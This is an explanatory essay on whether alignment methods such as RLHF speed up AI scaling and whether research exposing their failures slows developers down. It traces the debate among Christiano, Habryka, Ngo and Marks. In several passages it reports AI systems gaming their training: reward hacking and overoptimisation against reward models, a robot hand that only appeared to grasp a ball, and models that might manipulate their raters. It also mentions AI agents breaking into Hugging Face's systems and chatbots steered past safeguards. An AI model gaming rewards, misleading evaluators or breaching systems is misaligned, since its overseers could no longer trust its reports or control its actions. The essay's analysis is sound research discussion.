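# Alignment methods as a basis for scaling AI, and whether showing that they fail slows developers down

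## How a safety method can support the building of stronger AI

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Much of the research grew out of a worry that a powerful enough system could cause serious harm if it pursued a goal nobody gave it or hid what it had done. But a system that does what its developer wants is also a better product, and the companies that build the most powerful systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also do much of the alignment research. Some researchers therefore suspect that alignment work speeds the development of dangerous systems even as it makes present ones safer. If they are right, research that shows where alignment methods fail might slow those companies down, though it might also just help them fix the methods.

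An *alignment method* is a technique for making an AI system act as its developer intends. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a simple form of RLHF, the company behind a bank's chatbot pays people to compare pairs of answers and trains the chatbot towards the ones they prefer, until it stops inventing interest rates and declines to reveal other people's balances. A *capability* is something a system can do, safely or not. The chatbot's capabilities include translating a complaint from Polish and drafting a convincing letter for a fraudster. *Scaling* means building stronger systems with more computing power, data or training, as when the company trains the chatbot's successor on ten times as many chips.

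*Failure analysis* is research showing that a safety method does not do what its users believed, and why. Suppose a researcher finds that the chatbot still reveals balances when the request is written as computer code, and traces the fault to training in which every improper request was in plain English. A bug report alone would let the company block one more kind of request, but the explanation also gives it reason to doubt every rule the chatbot learned in the same way.

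*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a report on how public institutions should support alignment, defines alignment in terms of the developer's intentions, because companies generally limit what their systems will do for the public. A chatbot that refuses a customer's request may therefore be perfectly aligned.

### Usefulness and permission

An alignment method can support scaling by making a system more useful and therefore more profitable. Guest and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. RLHF made the model more useful, so users might pay more for it, and OpenAI would then have more profit to spend on later training runs. Rivals respond too, as when Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A more useful model can also help engineers with the software and data for the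 next one.

Charlie Steiner's *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats alignment as one kind of capability, on the grounds that a brilliant system is useless if it ignores its owner's wishes. Steiner worries that alignment research can make larger models more valuable economically before anyone knows how to make them safe.

Sometimes a method's safety gain is hard to separate from its capability gain. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give the example of truthfulness. A model may become more truthful because it gets more answers right, because its stated confidence better matches its accuracy, or because it reports honestly what it has learned. Any developer would want a model that gets more answers right, regardless of safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the capability side effects of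 safety work "capabilities externalities" and ask safety researchers to report how much a method raises scores for general ability alongside its effect on safety.

An alignment method also supports scaling by giving people a reason to approve it. Before a company trains or releases a stronger system, someone has to decide that the step is acceptable. Guest and colleagues call the people who make this decision "deployment decision-makers", by which they mean senior figures in AI companies and regulators. They extend the point to decisions about starting or continuing a training run, since a sufficiently capable model might be dangerous before anyone releases it. Engineers also have influence, because they can object or leave if they think the next run is reckless.

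Companies have made part of this process formal. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing organisation METR, counts twelve policies in which leading developers say how they will keep risks acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. A model at the "Critical" level also needs such safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and mitigates the severe risks covered by Californian law and the EU's AI Act.

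A developer can also set out its reasons in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. One of the premises may be that the alignment method works. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) comes close to stating the permission route outright. In August 2026 the company was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it checked its safeguards and gathered "more evidence of alignment". Starting the run depended partly on that evidence.

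A safety method's usefulness can encourage even a developer who cares nothing for safety to build stronger AI, while the permission it provides matters only where somebody would otherwise have said no. A company that would train its next model whatever the evidence showed may still earn money from its alignment methods, but it did not need the permission. The two routes also reinforce each other, because a developer who thinks a system is safer will put it to more uses and so earn more from it. Permission can be a mistake. Guest and colleagues warn of a false sense of security, where people think a system is safer than it is, and of a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for society.

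### Dual use and misuse

Writers on AI often call alignment methods "dual-use", but they use the term in different senses. Nuclear technology is dual-use because it can produce electricity or bombs. In AI safety, as Steiner points out, people also apply the word to any technique that advances both alignment and capabilities. In the sense that bears on scaling, a dual-use alignment method lowers some risks and also helps or encourages its developer to build stronger systems, even if nobody intends harm. Methods can be dual-use to different degrees. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, another forum essay, proposes comparing how much a technique hastens powerful AI with how much it improves the chance of a good outcome, which seems more sensible than sorting techniques into good and bad.

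Deliberate misuse is a separate problem. An aligned system serves whoever it is aligned to, and Guest and colleagues call it a "bad principal problem" when that party wants to do harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) discusses constitutional AI, which trains a model with feedback based on written principles. Its inventors acknowledged that the method could also make it "easier to train pernicious systems". *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) contends that censors already use alignment methods to control what people can learn from AI.

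The misuse argument depends on the method working. A censor who wants a chatbot to avoid a subject needs that training to be reliable, so an analysis showing that it fails would be unwelcome. If the concern is instead that developers will treat a method as permission to build stronger AI, the worst method is one that works well enough to win their trust and then fails on a stronger system.

### The claim in five links

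A failure analysis mainly affects permission, because it can change how far the developer trusts the training. Publishing the finding about the bank's chatbot doesn't make the chatbot any worse at answering ordinary customers, so the bank has much the same commercial reason to want it. Some failures do reduce usefulness directly, such as a coding assistant deleting its customers' files, but then the developer also has a strong commercial reason to fix the problem fast. Failure research can also steer other research. Hendrycks and Mazeika list identifying dead ends as one way present work can make future systems safer. That might help safety a good deal without delaying anything.

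For a failure analysis to slow scaling, five things have to happen:

1. A developer relies on the method, which means treating it as sufficient reason to train, use or release a system.
2. The analysis shows a failure that the developer had not foreseen.
3. The people who decide learn of the failure and believe it.
4. They change a decision because of it.
5. The delay lasts: no patch, substitute method or rival undoes it.

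The claim requires all five links to hold. If each link had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 17% chance (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17). These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the claim can be unlikely even with good evidence for one or two links.

If a company relies on a safety method to build stronger AI, there should be evidence of this in its documents. A safety case that names the method as a premise, or a Safety Advisory Group recommendation based on it, would be good evidence. Use of the method is much weaker evidence, since a company may train on human feedback only to please its customers. Guest and colleagues also warn of "safety-washing", meaning safety work that a company does more for appearance than for effect. Showing that such work fails may embarrass the company, but none of its plans depended on the work.

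Whether a failure was unforeseen depends on what the developer had written and tested beforehand. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, says he had long expected simple versions of the method to run into difficulties, partly because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI system's actions. A paper showing that human judges make mistakes would have told him little. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) offers better evidence of surprise. During limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not captured. But OpenAI found these failures by using the system itself. Outside researchers who want credit for surprising a developer would need the developer to make a similar admission about their findings.

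Citations by other researchers are weak evidence for the third link. The evidence has to come from people with the power to decide, in a form such as a board paper, testimony, or a regulator's letter that names the finding. This link may not hold, because gains in usefulness show up quickly in customers' reports and benchmark scores, whereas changes in large-scale risk, as Guest and colleagues note, may depend on rare circumstances that developers can't easily reproduce before release. Leaders can therefore know about a finding and still see the risk as remote. Wei Dai's *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025) assumes that leaders who understand an open problem are unlikely to deploy, but several commenters on the essay doubted this.

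The clearest evidence that a finding changed a developer's plans would be a plan from before the finding, a different plan from after it, and a statement by the people responsible that the finding was the cause. Real cases are less clear. OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 after its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its *Preparedness Framework* already required extra safeguards at that level. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had underscored their urgency. The date of the pause and the public explanation don't show how much each cause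 contributed, and neither cause was a published failure analysis.

Checking the last link requires following a case after the news coverage ends. After failures were found in the long-running model, OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and improve the training, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. The return of access doesn't show whether the repair was only a patch, which removes a failure but may leave its cause in place.

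Christiano gives broader reasons to doubt that a delay would last. He thinks developers could fix most of the problems RLHF addresses in other, cruder ways, and that a successful slowdown would tend to produce faster growth later, from a lower level of spending. Competition could also shorten a delay, since OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To establish that a delay lasted, one would want to know when the postponed training began, how large it was, and what competitors did in the meantime. The most important comparison is with a world in which nobody published the finding. Since nobody can observe that world, evidence for the link between the finding and a delay will usually be indirect.

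### Dropping a method and slowing down

A developer can abandon a method because of a failure analysis and still scale just as fast. Suppose the finding about computer code persuades the chatbot's maker to give up training on human comparisons. It could switch to imitation learning, in which a model copies examples that people have written, and finish the successor on the planned date. Such a switch is plausible, since Christiano judged in early 2023 that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF for commercial purposes, though others disagreed.

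In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and said it had temporarily slowed the pace of scaling. Yet it also reported applying its core alignment techniques at more stages of training, and improving its reward models (models that score another model's answers) to better detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. Anyone who judged the pace of AI by whether developers were abandoning their alignment methods would have missed this slowdown.

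The pause was also partial. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* stressed that the measures were not a development freeze. A developer can hold back one training run and move its chips and staff to another, so a single pause is weak evidence about scaling overall. Better evidence would be how much computing power the company uses in total, when its later training runs and releases happened, and whether those runs made up the lost time.

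## 2017 to 2023: training on human feedback, its known flaws and the dispute over its effects

People who argue that alignment research speeds up AI usually cite RLHF. Researchers at OpenAI developed it partly as a step towards safer methods, and the company then used it to build ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment. RLHF is also a good test of whether exposing a flaw slows developers down, because OpenAI researchers measured one of its central flaws before ChatGPT came out.

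Paul Christiano and his colleagues started training AI on human feedback in 2017, using simulated robots and Atari games. He recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that most machine-learning researchers he had talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in the approach's deeper problems. He hoped that a working version would motivate people to fix those problems. He considered using feedback from a program, but his manager Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more compelling.

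### How the training works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next fragment of text on web pages. GPT-3 wrote fluently but often did not do what users asked. With help from about 40 contractors, OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT in three steps.

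First, the contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step was ordinary supervised learning on about 13,000 prompts.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. The numbers should predict people's choices according to this rule:

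P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If the reward model gives answer a a score of 3 and answer b a score of 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers a is about 88%. Equal scores give a 50% chance. Training minimises −log P, where P is the predicted chance of the choice the contractor made. In this example, the loss is 0.13 if the contractor chose a and 2.13 if the contractor chose b, so the less likely choice changes the scores much more. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, which limits how accurately any reward model can predict their choices. In one test, reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose choices were not in the training data.

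The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Leaving out one term, the algorithm maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

over prompts x and answers y. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model from the first step gives it. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, the model loses 2.3β from its score for giving it. The omitted term mixes in some of GPT-3's original training, because RLHF had made the model worse at a few standard tests, including translation from French.

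Ouyang and colleagues say they added the penalty for drifting to "mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". So by March 2022 OpenAI expected that a model trained this way would exploit mistakes in its reward model.

### What the InstructGPT comparison showed

In the best-known result, the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good instruction-following. In tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on tests of bias. Most of these results help both safety and sales, and a developer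 that can satisfy users with a model a hundredth of the size has an obvious reason to adopt the method.

The 175-billion-parameter model in the famous comparison was plain GPT-3, with no fine-tuning, whereas InstructGPT had been through both imitation training and RLHF. The result therefore can't show that RLHF beats imitation. A more useful comparison is with a 175-billion-parameter model that had only been through the imitation step, which Ouyang and colleagues used as a common yardstick. InstructGPT beat it in 73.4% of comparisons, a substantial gain from the later steps. This comparison isn't perfectly fair either, because the reward model drew on rankings for about 33,000 more prompts, and OpenAI could have had the contractors write more demonstrations instead.

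### Overoptimisation, measured before ChatGPT

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a model trained against it for long enough will produce answers that score well without being good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (October 2022). It is a form of reward hacking and an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

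Such an experiment would have needed an enormous number of human judgements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90,000 of the pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold model scored the results.

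They optimised with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. They measured how far each process had moved the model by the KL divergence, which is the log ratio in the penalty above, averaged over the new model's answers. For best-of-n selection, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Its square root, d, is about 1.2 when choosing from 10 answers and about 2.4 when choosing from 1,000.

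For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where R is the improvement over the starting model, α reflects how fast selection helps at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors take over. Take the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1. True quality then peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and it is back to 0 when d = 10, where all that optimisation has achieved nothing. Beyond that point the answers are worse than the ones the model gave at the start. A developer watching only the proxy score wouldn't notice, because in the experiments the proxy score kept climbing, very roughly in proportion to d.

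The invented values keep the arithmetic simple but make the reward model look better than it should. Reaching d = 5 just by picking the highest-scoring answer would take around 200 billion answers to each question. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, or d ≈ 3.2. They chose the formula when they had data only up to 1,000 answers, so its fit at 60,000 confirmed a prediction.

Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d), which falls more gently after its peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, quality peaks at about 1.4 when d ≈ 2.7 and returns to 0 at d ≈ 7.4.

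Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers outside the range on which the reward model was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may reward length without limit. The researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

The same experiments also showed how to delay the decline. Larger reward models had a smaller β. In the best-of-n example, halving β to 0.05 moves the peak from d = 5 to d = 10 and doubles its height. More comparisons also helped, once there were more than about 2,000 of them. The researchers also calculated the effect of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model k times along the way. Under some simplifying assumptions, this should raise the final score by βd log k. In the reinforcement-learning example, four rounds would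 lift the score at d ≈ 7.4 from 0 to about 5.1. The paper warned of a failure, but developers could also use its results to predict how hard they could push the method and to push it harder.

In this setting, the penalty OpenAI was already using didn't improve the gold score attainable at a given distance from the starting model. It worked much like stopping training early, though the researchers cautioned that the result might depend on their settings.

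The experiment has an important gap because it treats the gold model as always right, while real people can be fooled. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand from the original 2017 work that learned only to appear to grasp a ball, which was enough to convince the people judging it. They also warn that their curves might not hold once models can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about six weeks after the paper. Christiano believes John Schulman's team built it, and Schulman co-wrote the paper, so OpenAI must have known about overoptimisation. But the problem is manageable for a chatbot that answers everyday questions, because the developer can ask people to rate the answers and stop training when the ratings fall. It is much harder to manage when people can't tell good answers from bad ones, and ChatGPT's commercial success didn't depend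 on solving that.

### The 2023 catalogue of flaws, and what developers did

In July 2023 Stephen Casper, Xander Davies and colleagues published the survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call a problem tractable if better techniques within RLHF could solve it, and fundamental if developers would have to replace RLHF or add other safeguards. They class careless or biased evaluators and the difficulty of testing reward models as tractable. The fundamental problems include that people cannot judge very difficult work, that a system can easily mislead them, and that no single reward function can represent a society whose members disagree. They also class reward hacking as fundamental, arguing that optimising hard against an imperfect measure will always tend to cause it. Gao's curves fit that classification, since a bigger reward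 model moves the peak further out without removing it.

The survey also proposed that developers disclose how they train with human feedback, including how they choose and instruct evaluators, how they build and test the reward model, and what other safeguards they use. The aim was to let outsiders audit the process.

Neither work appears to have led any developer to delay a model. A failure analysis can slow scaling only if developers didn't foresee the failure, and the leading companies had already expected most of what these two works reported. The works did influence other research. Some researchers had developed "direct" methods that train on human comparisons without a separate reward model, which might have seemed to prevent overoptimisation by leaving no reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these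 methods overoptimise as well, and that the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits them. Correcting for the length of answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Researchers are still refining the curves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derives a rule in which attainable performance grows roughly with √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. While data are plentiful, performance rises in proportion to d, as in the first term of Gao's formula. Once the model has drifted too far for the data, only more comparisons raise performance, and the gains are slow. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by about 41%. The rule is useful for budgeting human feedback, but it doesn't give developers a reason to stop.

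Developers still train against reward models in 2026, as OpenAI's safety measures from August of that year show. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) describes how Anthropic replaced human feedback with AI feedback in constitutional AI, then gave AI systems much of the work of writing tests and attacking models to find faults. This saves labour and allows far more comparisons, but an AI judge is also an imperfect measure.

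The disclosure standards seem to have had little effect. Ouyang and colleagues had already published much of what Casper's group later asked for, including the number of contractors, their rates of agreement and the size of the reward model. More recently, Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge), wrote in a reply to Ngo that he has been publishing less than before. He said that some of his work is routine, some involves proprietary details of Anthropic's training, and some would make models more commercially valuable, so he would have to argue with colleagues about releasing it.

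### Did research on RLHF speed up AI?

Two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano published a defence of the work he had done at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He argued that the work was useful because researchers have to build the simple version of a method before they can study how it fails, and because more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same techniques. He also made three main arguments about the work's downsides.

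He thought RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time, given how well imitation worked, and that other people would have developed it anyway once it became commercially important. He also argued that holding it back would create an "overhang", a gap between what AI systems could do and what people had got out of them so far, and that progress would jump when somebody closed the gap. He similarly preferred a world in which training a transformative AI system costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, because spending that has already grown has less room to rise suddenly.

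Christiano also compared withholding RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. That might keep taxes low, but it's a strange way to reduce the harm they do.

Much later, he added a footnote guessing that his work on RLHF and early language models might have put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, though not the top 10, and might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He called these wild guesses.

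Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he was "very confused" by the claim about revenue, so soon after ChatGPT. (Some copies of the exchange omit names, but Christiano's footnote refers to "Oliver's comments" and Ngo credits the argument to Habryka.) Habryka thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with at least half the effect.

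Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a free, convenient chat assistant and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, and that a version of ChatGPT trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect.

The two were closer than they first appeared, because Habryka assumed that total annual AI investment was $200 billion to $500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He estimated that an increase of that size would bring AGI (AI that can do most of what people can) forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated the effect of releasing ChatGPT at all as one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money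 to go disproportionately to companies aiming directly at AGI, and he thought there was some chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more drastically. He worried even more about the number of competitors, and about how hard regulation would become with Google and Microsoft both racing. He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, when it became the fastest-growing consumer product on record.

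If RLHF deserves half the credit for ChatGPT, Habryka's range comes to only about four to eight weeks. That is much longer than Christiano's few days, and both men based their numbers on little more than intuition.

In February 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. Conjecture objected that nobody should assume others were about to do the same work, since few researchers were working at the cutting edge and, before ChatGPT, they were under little market pressure. It added that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration this way, the accelerations would add up. It also rejected the overhang argument, because closing an overhang means discovering new capabilities, which is what one is supposed to be worried about. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering.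 A small circle of enthusiasts knew the trick for a few years before it became widely known, and companies then trained their models to use it. In Conjecture's view, the delay had slowed progress considerably.

Conjecture's remaining argument was that progress is roughly exponential, so a small gain early on has large consequences later. This overstates the effect of a one-time gain, which brings every later level of capability forward by the same amount of time. If capability doubles every year and somebody adds 1% to it today, it reaches any future level about five days sooner, whether that level is two years away or twenty, even though the absolute gap between the two curves widens. A change in the rate of growth would matter much more. If a dangerous level is ten years away and growth becomes 1% faster for the whole period, that level arrives about 36 days early. Conjecture's conclusion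 therefore depends on whether ChatGPT raised the growth rate by attracting money, people and competitors. Habryka's argument about the race supports that claim better than the exponential curve does.

### Would others have built it anyway?

The first part of Christiano's counterfactual is that imitation would have done nearly as well as RLHF. The InstructGPT paper, which he co-wrote, is evidence against this, since people preferred the RLHF model to the imitation-only one in almost three-quarters of comparisons. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, later concluded that RLHF had mattered for his own company's chatbot. Ngo quotes him as saying, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." But side-by-side comparisons don't measure how many fewer people would have used an imitation-only product.

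People in the debate have looked for cleaner evidence. Christiano compared two successive OpenAI models and said the difference between them was modest. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. But the two may also have differed in their underlying data, and the earlier one already depended on human ratings, so the comparison probably understates what human feedback contributed. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so erratically in early 2023 that he called it "economically unviable". He believed it had received supervised training without RLHF. But that was another commenter's guess, and the same commenter thought Microsoft had simply done the job badly. Other models without RLHF didn't have Sydney's habit of repeating itself.

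Christiano also argues that somebody else would soon have developed RLHF. Habryka said he would find this more convincing if there were RLHF teams that didn't trace back to Christiano's circle. He thought Anthropic was the only company besides OpenAI with an RLHF team, and its staff had largely come from OpenAI. DeepMind had one too, which produced a chatbot called Sparrow in 2022. But according to Ngo's history, Geoffrey Irving led that work, and he had built the language-model team at OpenAI that Christiano later took over. Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said he had expected the approach to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy". The three teams' common roots and Hassabis's doubts make it plausible that RLHF would have arrived a year or more later without the alignment researchers. A much longer delay seems unlikely, given how much money a working chatbot turned out to be worth.

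### Ngo's history and Marks's reply

Ngo argues in his August 2026 essay that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI at all three leading companies, and that the term "alignment research" lost most of its meaning in the process. He includes himself in this criticism. He worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and later at OpenAI.

Ngo recalls that at OpenAI, Schulman presented WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, as an alignment project because looking things up might make models more honest. That reasoning attracted several safety-minded researchers. WebGPT then became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which a member of the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and helped start its first large language model when the company's leaders were more interested in agents in virtual worlds. In its first paper, Anthropic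 set out to train a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Ngo points out that the company was creating the assistant so that it would have something to align.

Ngo's best argument is about overhangs. Using up an overhang now slows later progress only if something else is scarce by then. But Ngo describes people in AI safety finding reasons to speed up one input after another, including algorithms, investment, public awareness and the supply of researchers. If all of these become plentiful, only a shortage of computer hardware could still slow progress. Even that might not, because several prominent safety researchers now take seriously the possibility that AI systems could rapidly improve AI through software alone. Marks, who disagrees with Ngo about a great deal, accepts this criticism and calls the old overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

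Ngo's argument from InstructGPT is weaker. To argue against Christiano, he cites the size comparison and wrongly adds in brackets that the 175-billion-parameter model had been through supervised fine-tuning. The mistake probably comes from a chart in the paper that compares every model with the supervised one. The 73.4% result would have supported his argument better. He also passes on a suggestion by Beth Barnes, who founded METR, that the model may have been overfitted to the preferences of the contractors who trained it. The paper has some evidence against this, because a separate group of contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

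In his reply, Marks says he would have made most of the choices Christiano made, and that if those choices made things worse, he should change what he works on. He agrees that alignment research has often increased the commercial value of AI, but disputes Ngo's apparent assumption that its benefits were close to nothing. He argues that present AI systems could cause a lot of havoc but mostly don't. They write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, where people can monitor it, and they are of some use for work whose results are hard to check, including safety research. He thinks earlier safety work probably contributed to all of this. He also notes that intelligence is still by far the main thing AI companies compete on, with alignment secondary, which would limit how much alignment research can have accelerated the race.

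Marks also defends starting with RLHF on scientific grounds. If researchers had started with debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have told whether the debate itself helped or the system had only benefited from human labels.

Ngo replied that much of the good news was luck. Marks had asked him to weigh the good effects against the bad, but he declined because he doesn't believe anyone can reliably evaluate such counterfactuals. In his essay, he likewise says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He argues instead that people who keep producing the opposite of what they say they want shouldn't be trusted with great power, whatever the net effect. His argument therefore doesn't settle whether RLHF did more harm than good.

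Marks's counterfactual also has problems. Without the alignment researchers, commercial developers might have arrived at RLHF a year or two later for their own reasons, and today's systems might have been about as well behaved. A commenter on Ngo's essay called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to count the benefits of one's work as though nobody else would have done it, while discounting the harms because somebody else would have. By the same reasoning, if RLHF was coming soon anyway, Christiano's work did less harm than Habryka believed, but also less good.

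Christiano answered that doing it early let researchers start on the next thing. How much that was worth depends on what they did with the extra time. He has conceded that most of the follow-up work, including debate, didn't work well with models of GPT-3's generation, and that he had misjudged the necessary scale by a factor of about 100. He calls this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, since researchers could have waited and worked on methods suited to smaller models in the meantime. Ngo is harsher and says that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came", though Marks's team is still working on it.

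These estimates also put a rough limit on how much exposing RLHF's flaws could have delayed powerful AI by making the method less attractive. If RLHF brought powerful AI forward by a few days, persuading every developer to abandon it in 2022 would have delayed powerful AI by a few days. On Habryka's figures, the delay might have been a month or two. Even that was probably no longer possible by the time Casper and colleagues published their survey in mid-2023, because Google and Microsoft had already joined the race and wouldn't have left it over a flaw in one training method.

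## 2022 to 2024: arguments that partial safety can raise total risk

Between 2022 and 2024, several researchers extended the worry about RLHF to safety methods in general. They argued that a method can make each AI system safer and still raise total risk, because people respond to it by building stronger systems, releasing them sooner or trusting them with more. In some of these arguments people overrate the method, while in others they understand the risk and take it anyway. Failure analysis can correct an overestimate, but it helps much less when people already understand the risk.

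### Side effects on capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika compare three imaginary models. Model B does better than model A on a safety test but is otherwise no more capable. Model C matches B's improvement on the test but is also more capable than A. If a researcher reports only the safety scores, B and C look equally good. But a more capable model can do more harm by accident or through misuse, so C's safety score can't show whether the total risk has fallen.

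General advances in AI capabilities also improve many safety scores, which makes progress in safety hard to separate from progress in capabilities. For example, an AI agent that understands the world better gets more done and causes fewer unintended consequences. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want researchers to report a method's effects on both safety and capabilities. They give the example of anomaly detection, in which a system flags inputs unlike its training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, but some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy.

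Some researchers say they need stronger models to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected problems don't require stronger models. They also argue that safety researchers should leave work that might speed up AI to others, since other people will build stronger models anyway. Christiano later used much the same premise to defend such work.

They also consider the objection that safety work will make people feel safe and bring deployment forward. They reply briefly that many companies in 2022 didn't even have a safety research team, and so treat a false sense of security as something to guard against in future. A dozen leading developers have since published safety policies, which makes the objection more pressing. Measuring how much safety work adds to capability wouldn't address it, because a lie detector for AI might add nothing to a model's abilities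 and still lead a company's board to approve a much larger training run.

### Four ways for alignment work to backfire

In December 2023 Guest and colleagues described four problems through which alignment work could increase large-scale risks: the relative progress problem, the false sense of security problem, the dangerous valley problem and the bad principal problem, which concerns deliberate misuse.

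The relative progress problem arises when alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities more than it improves safeguards. Alignment research can make systems more profitable and produce ideas that help people build stronger ones. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, might help researchers detect deception, but one group that increased the length of text a model could handle said the work "would not have been possible" without ideas from interpretability. Researchers can also present capability work as safety work to win grants, especially from large programmes with vague definitions. Warnings about AI also draw attention to its power. Guest and colleagues point out that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were all founded partly because of concern about large-scale AI risks.

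They suspect that stray ideas and advertising have small effects, since many people were already trying to build stronger AI and its potential was already getting plenty of attention. Showing that an alignment method fails would do little to reduce either effect. A useful by-product of interpretability research stays useful even if the research never catches a deceptive model, and a dramatic demonstration of failure may itself advertise how powerful AI has become.

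The false sense of security problem depends on a mistake by decision-makers. They may think they have prevented misuse when users can still find a way round the safeguards. Guest and colleagues suggest Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, as a possible example. Internet trolls manipulated it into posting abuse in 2016, and the company took it down. Decision-makers may also forget what a method leaves out. A developer that trains a model to refuse advice on using viruses as weapons may feel reassured even though the model still gives such advice about other pathogens.

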